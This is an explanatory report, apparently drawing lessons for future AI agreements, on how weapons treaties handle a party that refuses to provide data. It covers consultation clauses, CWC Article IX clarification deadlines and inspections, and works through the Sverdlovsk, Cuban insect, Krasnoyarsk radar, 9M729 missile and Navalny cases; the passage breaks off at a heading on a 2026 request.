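# When a treaty party refuses to provide data: consultation, complaint and dispute procedures, and their use for AI agreements

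## What counts as refusing to provide data

Treaties that limit or ban weapons usually require their parties to supply information, so that each can check whether the others comply. A party that suspects another of a breach can request an explanation and, under some treaties, an inspection of the suspected site. The state that receives the request may leave it unanswered, reply without addressing the question, or turn the inspectors away. Governments developed procedures for these situations mainly for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and researchers have begun to study them as models for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI).

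The requested party is the state that must explain its conduct or hand over data. A refusal is any failure to provide data that a treaty procedure calls for. A state does not refuse in this sense if it stays silent on a matter that no treaty obliges it to discuss.

Most of the record comes from a few agreements. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968) forbids states without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection, to check that these states' nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) has only a small support unit, which had three staff and no mandate to detect or raise breaches, according to *Compliance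 and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019). The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, set up no independent body for their bilateral nuclear treaties and instead checked each other's compliance.

### How a treaty creates a duty to provide data

A state complies with a treaty when it meets its obligations under it. *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (Dunworth 2019) divides these obligations into primary ones, such as the ban on using chemical weapons, and secondary ones, such as the duty to give the OPCW specified information within a set time. Duties to provide data are secondary obligations.

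Some treaties require routine reporting. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, must declare their weapons, their former weapons plants and parts of their chemical industry without being asked. The yearly forms that parties to the Biological Weapons Convention send one another are politically but not legally binding, and Revill and colleagues note that participation remains limited.

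Other duties arise when someone asks a question, and the treaty's wording determines how much the requested party must provide. *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations* (2022), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention, under which the parties undertake to consult one another and to cooperate in solving problems. This consultation clause obliges the parties to discuss a concern but does not list what they must disclose. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* is far more exact. It gives the requested party at most ten days to send information "sufficient to answer the doubt or concern", together with an explanation of how that information resolves the matter. A reply that arrives on time but does not resolve the doubt therefore falls short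 of the duty, and so does not replying. However, the requesting state is the first to judge whether the answer is sufficient, and the requested party may sincerely disagree.

The last duty is to let inspectors in. Many inspections are routine, but a challenge inspection takes place at a suspected site, at another party's request and at short notice. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) examined who carries out 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms-control agreements, with AI oversight in mind. The parties inspect each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-sided agreements. International bodies carry out only 21 per cent of all the mechanisms but nine of the thirteen challenge verifications. Thirteen is a small number, but the pattern is plausible because a state under accusation has an obvious reason to distrust an inspector employed by its accuser.

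States can check some treaty compliance themselves through national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and other remote methods. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), these methods supplied most of the information that the United States and Russia needed to check each other. They work less well for chemical and biological weapons, because much of the equipment also has peaceful uses. Many states also cannot afford national technical means. Where remote sensing shows little, the other parties need the requested party's own data more.

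Ifft, in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, notes the usual distinction between monitoring, which is gathering all this information, and verification, which is using it to judge, at the political level, whether a party complies. Under the US–Russian treaties each government made that judgement for itself. In the OPCW, the technical staff supply the facts and the Executive Council, a body of member states, considers what they mean. However, UNIDIR's *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) observes that the Convention is rather vague about who finally determines that a state has broken it.

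### Withholding data and breaking the main ban

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits each party from developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling or retaining chemical weapons under any circumstances (Irish Treaty Series, 2000). A state can obey this ban and still fail to report as required. It can also lie in its declarations even if it files them all on time.

Refusing to provide data is easier to prove than hiding a stockpile. An accuser has to find the stockpile, and the state hiding it will try to prevent that. But everyone concerned can see a missed deadline or a locked gate, often on the same day. An accuser who can prove nothing about weapons may therefore still be able to prove a refusal beyond dispute.

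They also differ in seriousness. The Convention does not rank breaches by severity, so governments have had to do so in practice. When the United States was late in passing its implementing law and submitting its industry declaration, and many other parties submitted no declarations at all, the OPCW treated the lapses as deficiencies of implementation. UNIDIR reports that the OPCW avoided the word "non-compliance" so as not to create political animosity. Revill and colleagues list Egypt and South Korea among the states whose safeguards breaches the nuclear agency likewise did not call non-compliance. So a charge of refusal, though easy to prove, has little effect on its own. It has more if the refusal also counts as evidence of the hidden breach. Lawyers call this an adverse inference, a conclusion against a party drawn from its failure to produce evidence it controls.

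### The forms a refusal takes

Refusals range from doing nothing to withdrawing from the treaty's procedures altogether. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) reconstructs the disputes behind several of the examples below.

- Silence: at the end of 1999, more than two years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, almost a third of the initial declarations were still outstanding.
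- A reply that does not answer: Russia met American charges about its 9M729 cruise missile with the general assurance that all its programmes complied with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.
- A counter-question or counter-charge: the Soviet Union, under pressure over a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, objected that new American radars in Greenland and Britain broke the same treaty.
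- A claim that the matter lies outside the treaty: Soviet officials maintained that the Krasnoyarsk radar tracked objects in space, a purpose the treaty did not restrict.
- A plea of secrecy or security: a government, to take an invented case, withholds a factory's production records because they would reveal a company's process or a military programme.
- Denial of access: North Korea in 1993 refused a special inspection, which is an IAEA inspection outside the routine for cases where a state's information is inadequate; Iran too has kept IAEA inspectors out of places they asked to see.
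- Suspension of the treaty: Russia in 2023 suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, and with it the exchange of data.

One dispute can involve several of these. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required large early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country and face outward, and the Krasnoyarsk radar did neither. The United States raised this in 1983 in the commission set up for such questions. The Soviet Union denied any breach, proposed a definition of "periphery" that would cover the site, and made its counter-charge, which in Podvig and Woolf's view had some technical merit. In 1987 it let three members of the US Congress visit. They doubted that the radar was much use for tracking objects in space, and the Soviet representatives had to concede the point in the commission. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to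 dismantle the radar. The claim that it lay outside the treaty failed because it was specific enough for others to test, and they would have had nothing to test if the Soviet Union had stayed silent.

The missile dispute shows how much the quality of an answer depends on the question. American officials first raised their concern in 2013 and made it public in 2014, but they named the missile only in late 2017 and described the alleged violation publicly a year later. Russia complained throughout that it had seen no evidence. Podvig and Woolf think it virtually certain that the Russians knew which missile the Americans meant, so the complaint was at least partly a pretext. Yet the United States never released its evidence that Russia had tested the missile to a forbidden range from a fixed launcher and had also tested it from a mobile one. The two governments never agreed on the facts. The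 Chemical Weapons Convention partly guards against this by requiring a state that asks for a challenge inspection to supply all appropriate information on which its concern rests.

### Why a refusal is hard to read

A violator and a compliant state with secrets to protect may refuse in the same way, sometimes in the same words. The Soviet Union was in breach at Krasnoyarsk but denied it. UNIDIR's account suggests that the declarations missing in 1999 were missing because of slow preparation at home, officials who did not know what the treaty required, and a lack of technical staff or of the necessary laws. Revill and colleagues consider outright violations of weapons treaties rare, so a fair share of refusals probably come from states hiding nothing forbidden.

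Secrecy is the hardest of these excuses to assess because it is often legitimate. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an inspected state the right to protect sensitive installations and confidential data unrelated to the treaty. A violator can invoke the same right, and outsiders cannot tell whether the data are unrelated without seeing at least some of them. A compliant state may also fear that its accuser is using the procedure to spy on it or embarrass it. The Convention requires parties to refrain from unfounded inspection requests, and if a state abuses its right to request one, the Executive Council considers whether to charge it part of the cost.

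A procedure can make innocent refusal rarer, so that the other parties can infer more from the refusals that remain. States that refuse out of ignorance or lack of staff can be helped. OPCW officials travelled to member states to urge them to finish their initial declarations and, where possible, collected the papers on the spot. For states that fear losing secrets, the main remedy is managed access. This is inspection under agreed limits, such as shrouds over equipment, that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspected state may propose an alternative to full access, but it must then make every reasonable effort to agree with the inspectors on another way of establishing the facts. A state that turns down every such arrangement has a much weaker claim that secrecy was its only concern.

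The other response is to attach a consequence to the refusal, whatever the reason for it. Inspectors under the Convention must report on the degree and nature of the access and cooperation they received, so they record obstruction even if they find no weapons. The Executive Council can ask a state to fix the problem by a deadline, and the conference of all the parties can restrict the state's rights under the treaty if it fails to do so. But a penalty for refusal applies equally to a violator and to a compliant state that has something to protect, so governments are unlikely to accept it unless the treaty also offers a safe way to answer.

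### The usual order of steps

Most treaties on these weapons have procedures that gradually increase pressure on the requested party, which Dunworth calls a compliance "ladder". The first step is consultation, in a standing commission, at a special meeting or through ordinary diplomatic channels. If that does not settle the matter, a party can make a clarification request, a formal question that the treaty requires the requested party to answer, usually by a deadline. A group of states did this in 2021, when they questioned Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny.

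The next step is inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the requested party cannot veto a challenge inspection. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all Executive Council members vote within twelve hours to stop it, and neither the requesting nor the requested party takes part in that decision. The requested party can still physically block the inspectors, in which case the treaty body or another party may formally refer the case to the UN Security Council. Finally, other parties can respond on their own by imposing sanctions, withdrawing from the treaty or taking countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may use to induce another to stop breaching its obligations.

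Parties do not always have to take these steps in order. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention should first try to clarify matters among themselves "whenever possible", but they may demand an inspection at once. Some treaties lack the middle steps. After inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, the two governments had only a commission, their own satellites and the option of leaving. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. Dunworth adds that moving to a stronger step takes institutions and sustained political support, and that without them a dispute can stay at an early step for years.

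The Security Council can probably act on a grave case even if the treaty does not mention the Council, because its authority covers all threats to international peace and security. Under the UN Charter, a decision on anything but procedure needs the votes of nine of the Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. A permanent member can therefore block a resolution ordering it, or a state it wishes to shield, to hand over data.

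## Consultation clauses: a duty to meet without a duty to disclose

Consultation is a discussion between treaty parties about a problem with how the treaty is working or how one of them is observing it. It is usually the first step when one party suspects another of a breach, and it demands the least of the party asked to consult. A consultation clause gives each party the right to such a discussion and obliges the others to take part in good faith. It does not normally oblige anyone to produce a particular document, accept the other side's version of events or reach an agreement.

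A clarification request is stricter than a consultation because it requires an answer to a stated question. In a negotiation, the parties try to settle what their obligations will be, whereas in a consultation they discuss whether one party is meeting the obligations it already has. In adjudication, a court or tribunal finds the facts, applies the law and gives a decision that binds both sides. A court may also hold a party's silence against it. Nobody in a consultation can do that on behalf of the rest, so each government draws its own conclusions.

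In practice these processes overlap. Soviet officials answered the American complaint about the Krasnoyarsk radar by proposing a definition of "periphery", which turned a consultation into a negotiation over what the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty meant. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have instead added something close to a clarification request to their consultation clause.

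### Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention

Article V requires parties to consult and cooperate on "any problems" that arise over the Convention's objective or application (full text in UN Library Geneva, 2022). This duty is very broad, but the article sets no deadline and creates no body to hold the discussion. Parties may also consult through "appropriate international procedures" within the United Nations, though the article doesn't name any. According to UNIDIR, this could mean the Security Council or some other UN process.

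The parties have filled in the details at review conferences, held about every five years. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Background information document* (2018), the first, in 1980, agreed that any party could request a consultative meeting of experts, open to all parties. The second, in 1986, called on states to cooperate with such a meeting and allowed them to request specialised help through UN procedures. UNIDIR points out that no permanent member of the Security Council can veto a request of this kind.

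The third conference set the timetable in 1991. A party that wants a meeting writes to the depositaries (Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), which hold the treaty's official papers. They must inform all the other parties at once, hold an informal meeting within 30 days to make the arrangements, and convene the formal meeting within 60 days of receiving the request. The states that attend share the costs. The party with the complaint may first consult the suspected state privately, but does not have to.

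Jean Pascal Zanders, a researcher on chemical and biological weapons, traced this history for The Trench (2022). He notes that the word "clarification" does not appear in the treaty. The 1986 and 1991 conferences introduced it by agreeing that parties would help a consultative meeting clarify ambiguous and unresolved matters. In his reading, this gave each party a right to ask for clarification and obliged the party asked to respond. In its *Final Document* (1996), the fourth review conference recalled that the parties had agreed to give a "specific, timely response" to any allegation of a breach.

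Those words are useful, but nobody has defined them. The 30- and 60-day limits apply to the meeting, not the answer, so a requested party can comply by sending a delegation that discloses nothing. A review conference does not amend the treaty, and lawyers can dispute how firmly its understandings bind the parties.

The rules on decisions also favour the requested party. For cases without consensus, the 1991 conference merely referred to the review conferences' rules of procedure. In practice the parties have sought consensus, so the suspected state, which attends the meeting, can withhold its agreement from any finding against it. Parties have called a formal meeting only twice, Cuba in 1997 and Russia in 2022. The second meeting also failed to agree on an outcome, according to its *Final report* (2022).

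### The two American–Soviet commissions

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission, a permanent body in which the United States and the Soviet Union were to consider questions about compliance and situations that either might find ambiguous. Delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year. The parties undertook to provide "on a voluntary basis such information as either Party considers necessary" to assure confidence in compliance. Either side could therefore say what information it thought necessary, but the other could refuse to provide it.

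The commission met in private, and neither side could publish its proceedings without the other's consent. This let officials discuss secret weapons and let a government change its behaviour without a public retreat. The Soviet Union seems to have done so in the mid-1970s. American officials had noticed that the radar of a Soviet air-defence system, the SA-5, appeared to be tracking long-range missiles in flight, and the treaty forbade testing air-defence equipment for that purpose. They raised it in the commission. According to a 1978 State Department report to Congress, the Soviet delegation denied any such test, and the activity stopped soon afterwards. The Soviet Union also made complaints, including one about shelters that the United States had put over missile silos during building work. The Americans later made the shelters smaller.

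The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, had a Special Verification Commission. It met whenever either party requested, and its task was to "resolve" questions of compliance, a stronger word than the ABM Treaty's "consider". But the treaty gave it no chairman from a third country, no deadline and no list of data the parties had to produce. If the parties disagreed, the commission could not decide between them. These limits mattered less while inspectors were visiting missile sites, because both governments had the same facts. After inspections ended in 2001, the commission had only the information each government chose to bring, and it did not meet between 2003 and 2016.

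### Sverdlovsk: a prompt answer that was false

In April 1979, people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a Soviet city with a military microbiology institute. In March 1980, during the first review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva, the United States asked the Soviet government whether the outbreak had come from a biological agent held in quantities that the Convention did not allow. Within days, Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals and accused the Americans of trying to discredit the treaty.

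UNIDIR treats these exchanges as bilateral consultations under Article V and considers that such early uses had limited success. The March 1980 conference had established the right to call a meeting of all the parties, but no party used that right over Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government kept blaming tainted meat for the outbreak, and in 1988 it sent doctors to the United States to present the evidence.

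In May 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, said in a newspaper interview that military work had caused the outbreak. Independent scientists could now investigate on site, and *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) reports what Matthew Meselson and colleagues found when they interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. The KGB had confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists had kept notes and tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. Most of those who fell ill had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, and livestock had died further along the same line, a pattern that bad meat would not have produced. The researchers identified at least 66 deaths.

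Russia's admission came twelve years after the American question, and consultation had done little to bring it about. The Soviet Union gave a specific and timely answer, the two qualities that the parties later asked for. But the answer was untrue, and Article V gave the United States no means of checking it on site.

### Cuba's complaint about an insect

Cuba's complaint of 1997, the first to go through the full multilateral procedure, concerned *Thrips palmi*, an insect that feeds on crops. *Cuba BW allegations* (1997), by VERTIC, a London research centre on treaty verification, sets out the allegation. On 21 October 1996 a single-engined American crop-spraying aircraft, which the US State Department used to destroy narcotic crops, crossed Cuban airspace on an authorised flight to Grand Cayman. The crew of a Cuban airliner reported that the American aircraft appeared to be spraying something.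 On 18 December Cuban authorities found the first signs of the insect in the region the aircraft had crossed. They argued that the pest was new to Cuba and that the affected area was 600 kilometres from the part of Cuba closest to countries that already had the insect.

Cuba asked the United States on 26 December to explain what the aircraft had done. The United States replied in February, on the 2nd according to The Trench or the 12th according to VERTIC. It said the pilot had seen the airliner below him and switched on a smoke generator to mark his position. In May, after Cuba had taken its charge to the UN Secretary-General, the State Department called the charge "deliberate disinformation" and said the tank that normally held the spray had been full of fuel for the long flight. Cuba responded to these claims in a technical report enclosed with the *Letter dated 26 June 1997 from the Permanent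 Representative of Cuba* to the UN.

On 30 June Cuba invoked Article V and asked Russia, as a depositary, to call a meeting. The informal meeting took place on 31 July, and the formal one opened on 25 August, 56 days after the request. VERTIC counted 75 parties attending. Some of them doubted whether the Convention covered insects. Britain's 1969 draft had referred to disease by "infection or infestation", but the negotiators removed those words when they dropped the ban on use that contained them. The doubters, including the United States, agreed to hear Cuba without prejudice to that question, which they might well have had to argue first in a court.

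Each side had thirty minutes to present its case and then made a further statement. Other delegations also gave their views. Cuba asked the meeting to set up a mechanism for investigating its suspicions. The United States objected that the facts and clarifications it had already supplied resolved those suspicions. The meeting did not act on the request, and Cuba did not pursue it through other UN channels.

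The parties then disagreed about what the duty to consult required. According to the meeting's *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997), some thought the meeting had not had time to resolve every ambiguity in Cuba's complaint. Others considered that the states concerned had met their obligation to consult and cooperate simply by holding the meeting. On that view, a requested party fulfils Article V by attending, however little it explains. Article V can also be read more strictly, because it requires parties to cooperate in "solving" a problem, but no one at the meeting had the authority to choose between the two readings.

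The parties compromised by continuing in writing. They had until 27 September to submit observations, including from their technical experts. The British chairman, Ian Soutar, then reviewed these with six vice-chairmen, from Brazil, Canada, Iran, the Netherlands, Nigeria and Russia. Twelve or thirteen states submitted observations (The Trench and UNIDIR differ on the number), and Cuba and the United States could comment on them. Several states found the charge unsubstantiated or saw no causal link, while others remained unconvinced or could not decide in the time available. On 15 December, almost a year after Cuba's first question, Soutar informed the parties that it had not "proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion". He cited the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time.

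No later evidence has settled the matter, though the insect was certainly in Cuba. *First report of Thrips palmi in Cuba* (1997), a notice from the European plant-health organisation EPPO, accepted that it was present but took no position on how it had arrived. In *Further details on Thrips palmi in Cuba* (1997), EPPO estimated that it had infested 9,000 hectares of crops. EPPO dated the insect's discovery to March 1997, three months after the date Cuba gave, though that may only reflect when Cuba notified the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

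It is more striking that neither side sought much evidence, even though some of the available steps would have required no disclosure by the United States. The Trench lists several steps that neither government took. Cuba seems never to have challenged the United States to prove that the aircraft's equipment could not disperse insects or their eggs, and the Americans did not address the point. The United States did not ask for an international investigation in Cuba or for an independent genetic analysis to trace where the insects came from. Cuba could have requested an investigation of alleged use under the UN Secretary-General. The meeting could also have sought outside expertise, and UNIDIR suggests the World Meteorological Organization as one possible source.

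### The Krasnoyarsk radar: an answer that others could test

The Krasnoyarsk radar was a very large building that satellites could photograph. When the United States raised it in the Standing Consultative Commission in 1983, it already knew the radar's location and orientation, the two features that the ABM Treaty restricted, so it needed no Soviet data on either. The Soviet Union responded about the radar's purpose, saying it was for tracking objects in space.

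The United States soon took the dispute outside the commission. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the radar was almost certainly a violation, and it later made clear that it would not conclude a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons while the problem remained. The Soviet Union halted construction in 1987, the same year that members of Congress visited the site and cast doubt on the Soviet explanation. It agreed to dismantle the radar in September 1989, six years after the first complaint. A month later Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar had been an open violation of the treaty.

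It is hard to say how much of this the commission achieved. The concession came from a new Soviet leadership that wanted better relations and further arms treaties, and might have come without any consultation. But the commission had at least obtained a definite explanation, which the Soviet side later had to withdraw in the same commission.

### The 9M729 missile: no agreed facts

In 2013, American officials first asked Russia about a ground-launched cruise missile that they believed it had tested to a range forbidden by the INF Treaty. Russian officials replied that they had looked into the matter and considered it closed. The United States did not call a session of the treaty's Special Verification Commission until November 2016. A second session followed in December 2017, shortly after Washington publicly identified the missile as the 9M729.

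Once Russia had been given the missile's name, it could no longer say it didn't know which one the Americans meant, and its answers became more definite. It acknowledged the 9M729 but said its maximum range was 480 kilometres, just under the treaty's limit. In January 2019 it showed a launcher and a missile container to foreign military attachés. The United States stayed away and argued that nobody could judge a missile's range by looking at its container.

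Russia made charges of its own. The most substantial was that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles. The United States replied that those launchers lacked the necessary equipment and software. In August 2019, just over two weeks after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-based cruise missile from a launcher in the same family, the Mk 41. The Pentagon maintained that the setup differed from the one in Romania. Still, the test suggests that the United States should have answered Russia more fully, even if Russia had raised the issue partly to deflect attention from its own missile.

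More than six years passed between the first American question and the end of the treaty. Evidence since then favours the American account. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, told Reuters in October 2025 that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and a military source said one of these missiles had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Both claims come from a country at war with Russia, and a missile made in 2025 may differ from those that Russia tested before 2014. But if the distance is even roughly right, it is very hard to reconcile with a maximum range of 480 kilometres.

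### Would a duty to disclose have helped?

Critics can argue from these cases that consultation fails because it cannot compel disclosure. In none of them did the clause itself make an unwilling government disclose the decisive fact. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, similarly concluded after Russia's 2022 meeting that the Article V procedures had done nothing meaningful to resolve compliance concerns. Consultation can even make refusal easier, because a government that has attended and made a statement can claim to have done its duty. In 1997 the United States cited the explanations it had already given as a reason to oppose an investigation.

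Sverdlovsk and the 9M729 support this argument best, because in each case a government gave an untrue or very doubtful answer that the other side could not check. But a bare duty to answer would not have changed much, since the Soviet Union did answer in 1980 and Russia eventually gave a figure for its missile's range. The United States needed access to Sverdlovsk and its patients, and in the missile dispute, flight-test data or a demonstration that both sides would accept. It would also have had to show more of its own evidence, which it was unwilling to do for fear of exposing its collection methods. A duty to disclose therefore helps only if someone can test what the requested party discloses, and sometimes only if the accuser discloses something too.

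The Cuban case gives weaker support. The United States kept control of the aircraft and its records, but nobody asked it for the most important test. Soutar concluded that the Convention needed an effective verification protocol, which states were then negotiating. The negotiations failed in 2001, and the Convention still has no such protocol.

Defenders of consultation reply that it puts the parties' positions on record. Even a false answer is of some use to the accuser if it is specific, because evidence may later contradict it. The Soviet account of tainted meat implied a certain pattern of illness, and Meselson's team found a different one. A visit by three members of Congress discredited the claim about tracking objects in space. Russia's figure of 480 kilometres can be checked in the same way if someone recovers a missile and can work out where it came from. The general assurances that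 Russia gave before 2017 offered nothing to test, so an accuser has good reason to ask narrow questions early.

The value of the record depends on who can read it. The Standing Consultative Commission kept its proceedings private. In the Cuban case, Soutar circulated the states' observations to all the parties. But according to Think Global Health, only the procedural report of the 1997 meeting was ever made public, whereas the 2022 meeting left at least 71 public documents. A government risks more embarrassment by abandoning a public statement than a private one, so publication helps an accuser who wants to hold the government to its answer but hinders one who wants it to change course.

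The hope of a quiet correction depends on the second of these possibilities, and the SA-5 radar is the best example. The Soviet Union stopped without admitting anything, which gave the United States what it wanted. But it only had to end a type of test, not give up a weapon or an expensive installation. The Krasnoyarsk dispute also ended in a correction, though not a quiet one. In the missile dispute, the United States began privately and withheld the missile's name for years, and Russia used the time to move from testing to deployment. Private talks alone evidently do not persuade a government to give up something it values.

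Consultation can also prepare the way for stronger steps, and the 9M729 case partly supports its defenders on this point. After five years of inconclusive talks, the NATO allies jointly declared in December 2018 that the missile violated the treaty, two months before the United States gave notice of withdrawal. They would probably have been slower to agree if the United States had withdrawn in 2014. Cuba, by contrast, took no further action after its consultation meeting, although the 1991 rules still allowed it to complain to the Security Council. The Trench concludes that the meeting managed the conflict well even though it settled nothing about the insects. UNIDIR likewise calls it a procedural success and singles out three features as worth copying: the mixed group of vice-chairmen, the one-month limit for observations and the second round of comments.

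All these benefits take time, and the requested party often gains from delay. The Soviet Union kept building at Krasnoyarsk for about four years after the first complaint. The 60-day rule of the Biological Weapons Convention limits only the wait for a meeting, so it does not prevent delay in the dispute that follows. Delay can also hurt a state that has done nothing wrong. If the United States was innocent in 1997, the passage of time helped to deny it a finding of innocence.

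## Clarification requests with a deadline

Unless a consultation clause sets a deadline, a government can put off answering a question indefinitely by saying that it is still looking into the matter. The United States took more than five weeks to answer Cuba's question about the crop-spraying aircraft, and this was not late because the Biological Weapons Convention set no deadline. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States would have been in breach after ten days, whether or not the aircraft had released the insects.

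A deadline also sets when the requesting state can reasonably take a stronger step. Without one, that state has to pick the moment itself and may look hasty. But few governments can finish a serious inquiry within a ten-day deadline, so an honest state may have to send a partial answer, which can look evasive.

### Article IX, step by step

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives a suspicious party two main ways to ask another state for clarification. One of them, in paragraph 2, is to write directly to that state, which has ten days to answer. The paragraph provides no next step if the answer is late or inadequate.

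Under paragraph 4, the question goes through the Executive Council, which has 41 member states. The table lists the stages, with dates calculated from 5 March 2026, when five European governments submitted a request about Russia.

| Time allowed | Step | Date for a request of 5 March |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | A party asks the Council to obtain clarification from another party (paragraph 4) | 5 March |
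| 24 hours | The Council forwards the request through the OPCW's Director-General (4a) | By 6 March |
| 10 days from receipt | The requested party sends its clarification to the Council (4b) | By 15 March, if it receives the request on 5 March |
| 24 hours from the answer | The Council takes note of the clarification and forwards it to the requesting party (4c) | The day after the answer, at the latest |
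| No limit | If the requesting party considers the answer inadequate, it may ask the Council to obtain more (4d) | Open |
| No limit | The Council may call on the Director-General to set up a group of experts, who report on the facts (4e) | Open |
| No limit | If the requesting party is still dissatisfied, it may request a special session of the Council (4f) | Open |
| After 60 days | If the doubt remains, the party may request a special session of the Conference, the meeting of all the parties (7) | After 4 May |

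Three other paragraphs surround this sequence. Paragraph 3 lets a party ask the Council to help clarify a situation, and the Council must then share any relevant information it holds. The suspected state does not have to do anything. The UK government (2024) used this paragraph to repeat a request for the Council's help in clarifying reports that Russian forces had breached the Convention in Ukraine. Paragraph 5 lets a state under suspicion ask the Council to clarify the matter. Under paragraph 6 the Council must tell all parties about any request for clarification, so a government cannot keep the existence of a complaint private, as the Americans and Soviets could in their commission.

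The time limits cover only the early stages. After the first answer, the requesting party decides when to ask for more, and the Council decides whether to appoint experts. No deadline applies to the second answer or to the experts' report. The experts examine "all available information and data", but paragraph 4 gives them no power to enter the country or order anyone to produce documents. Missing the ten-day deadline has no automatic consequence under the paragraph either, so a requesting party that hears nothing has to take the next step itself.

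The 60 days run from the submission of a request to the Council, so a direct question under paragraph 2 does not start them. A party that believes its doubts are urgent can ask for a special session of the Conference before the 60 days end. In either case, Article VIII requires the support of one-third of the members, or about 64 of the Convention's 193 parties. Special sessions of the Council and the Conference may both "recommend any measure" they consider appropriate, but these paragraphs do not empower either body to order the requested party to disclose anything.

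### The questions of 2021

Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight within Russia on 20 August 2020. Doctors treated him in Omsk, Siberia, and two days later he was flown to the Charité hospital in Berlin. German experts concluded that he had been poisoned with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed by Soviet chemists. An OPCW team then collected its own samples in Germany, and the OPCW's laboratory and certified laboratories in France and Sweden analysed them and confirmed the German finding (Quinn 2021, *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*).

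On 5 October 2021, 45 states questioned Russia under paragraph 2. Britain submitted the request during a session of the Executive Council. According to Meier and Kelle (2021), the states asked what Russia had done about the incident in light of its obligations, what its investigations had concluded, what it intended to do next, and where its planned cooperation with the OPCW stood. The last question referred to a visit by OPCW experts that Russia had proposed in October 2020. Russia and the OPCW had never agreed on the terms.

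Meier and Kelle note that the request was mild. The 45 states asked whether Russia had met its duty under Article VII to enforce the ban on chemical weapons at home, and did not accuse Russia of breaking the ban itself. Russia could therefore have answered by describing a police inquiry, without admitting that the state was involved. The United States made the request seem less mild by declaring, in support of it, that Russian agents had poisoned Navalny. Even so, the questions were narrow, and Russia had the means to answer them.

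Russia replied on 7 October, eight days before the deadline, with a 235-page document. According to Meier and Kelle, it contained letters to and from the OPCW, exchanges with the German, French and Swedish authorities, news articles, and parliamentary questions from the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland. Germany responded that the document answered none of the questions. Alexander Shulgin, then Russia's representative at the OPCW, called it a "worthy and legally calibrated response" and stressed that it had come before the deadline.

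Russia also used paragraph 2 to put questions to Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, which therefore became requested parties too. They answered on 18 October, eleven days after the request. Russia accepted the replies as being on time but objected to their content. The Russian Federation's *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2021), a note that the OPCW distributed that November at Russia's request, listed the questions that Russia considered unanswered and called the replies "bereft of substance", which was also the other side's complaint about Russia.

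Some of Russia's questions seem to have had little to do with compliance. Several were about Maria Pevchikh, a colleague of Navalny's who, by Russia's account, had carried a water bottle with traces of the poison to Berlin. Russia also asked who had accompanied Navalny on the flight. Germany replied that nobody from its government had been on board, and that the traces on the bottle, which had come from Navalny's hotel room, matched those in his body.

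The request for the poison's chemical formula was more serious. Russian officials maintained that samples taken in Omsk showed no nerve agent, and the formula would have helped to test that claim. Germany referred them to the OPCW's report, but the published version omitted the formula. Russia said Germany had insisted on the omission. Governments have good reason not to publish the structure of an unlisted nerve agent. But the accusers believed that Russia had invented this one, so giving Russia the formula in confidence would have spread little dangerous knowledge. They may have been more worried about showing Russia how their laboratories had detected the poison. Britain reasonably pointed out that Russian doctors had had full access to the patient and could have looked for the poison themselves.

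The 45 states repeated their questions on 5 November. The Trench's *OPCW*, an account of that year's Conference, records a joint statement by 55 states on the case. After Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024, 47 States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention complained in their *Joint Statement on the Tragic Death of Aleksey Navalny* that Russia had still sent no substantive response. The 47 states were still relying on paragraph 2 more than two years after the ten-day deadline had passed.

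They had reasons for caution. Meier and Kelle warned in 2021 that Russia might answer further pressure with requests of its own, or even threaten to leave the Convention. The largest of these statements also had only fifty-five signatories, fewer than a special session of the Conference would have required, and some of those states might have hesitated to go that far.

### The epibatidine request of 2026

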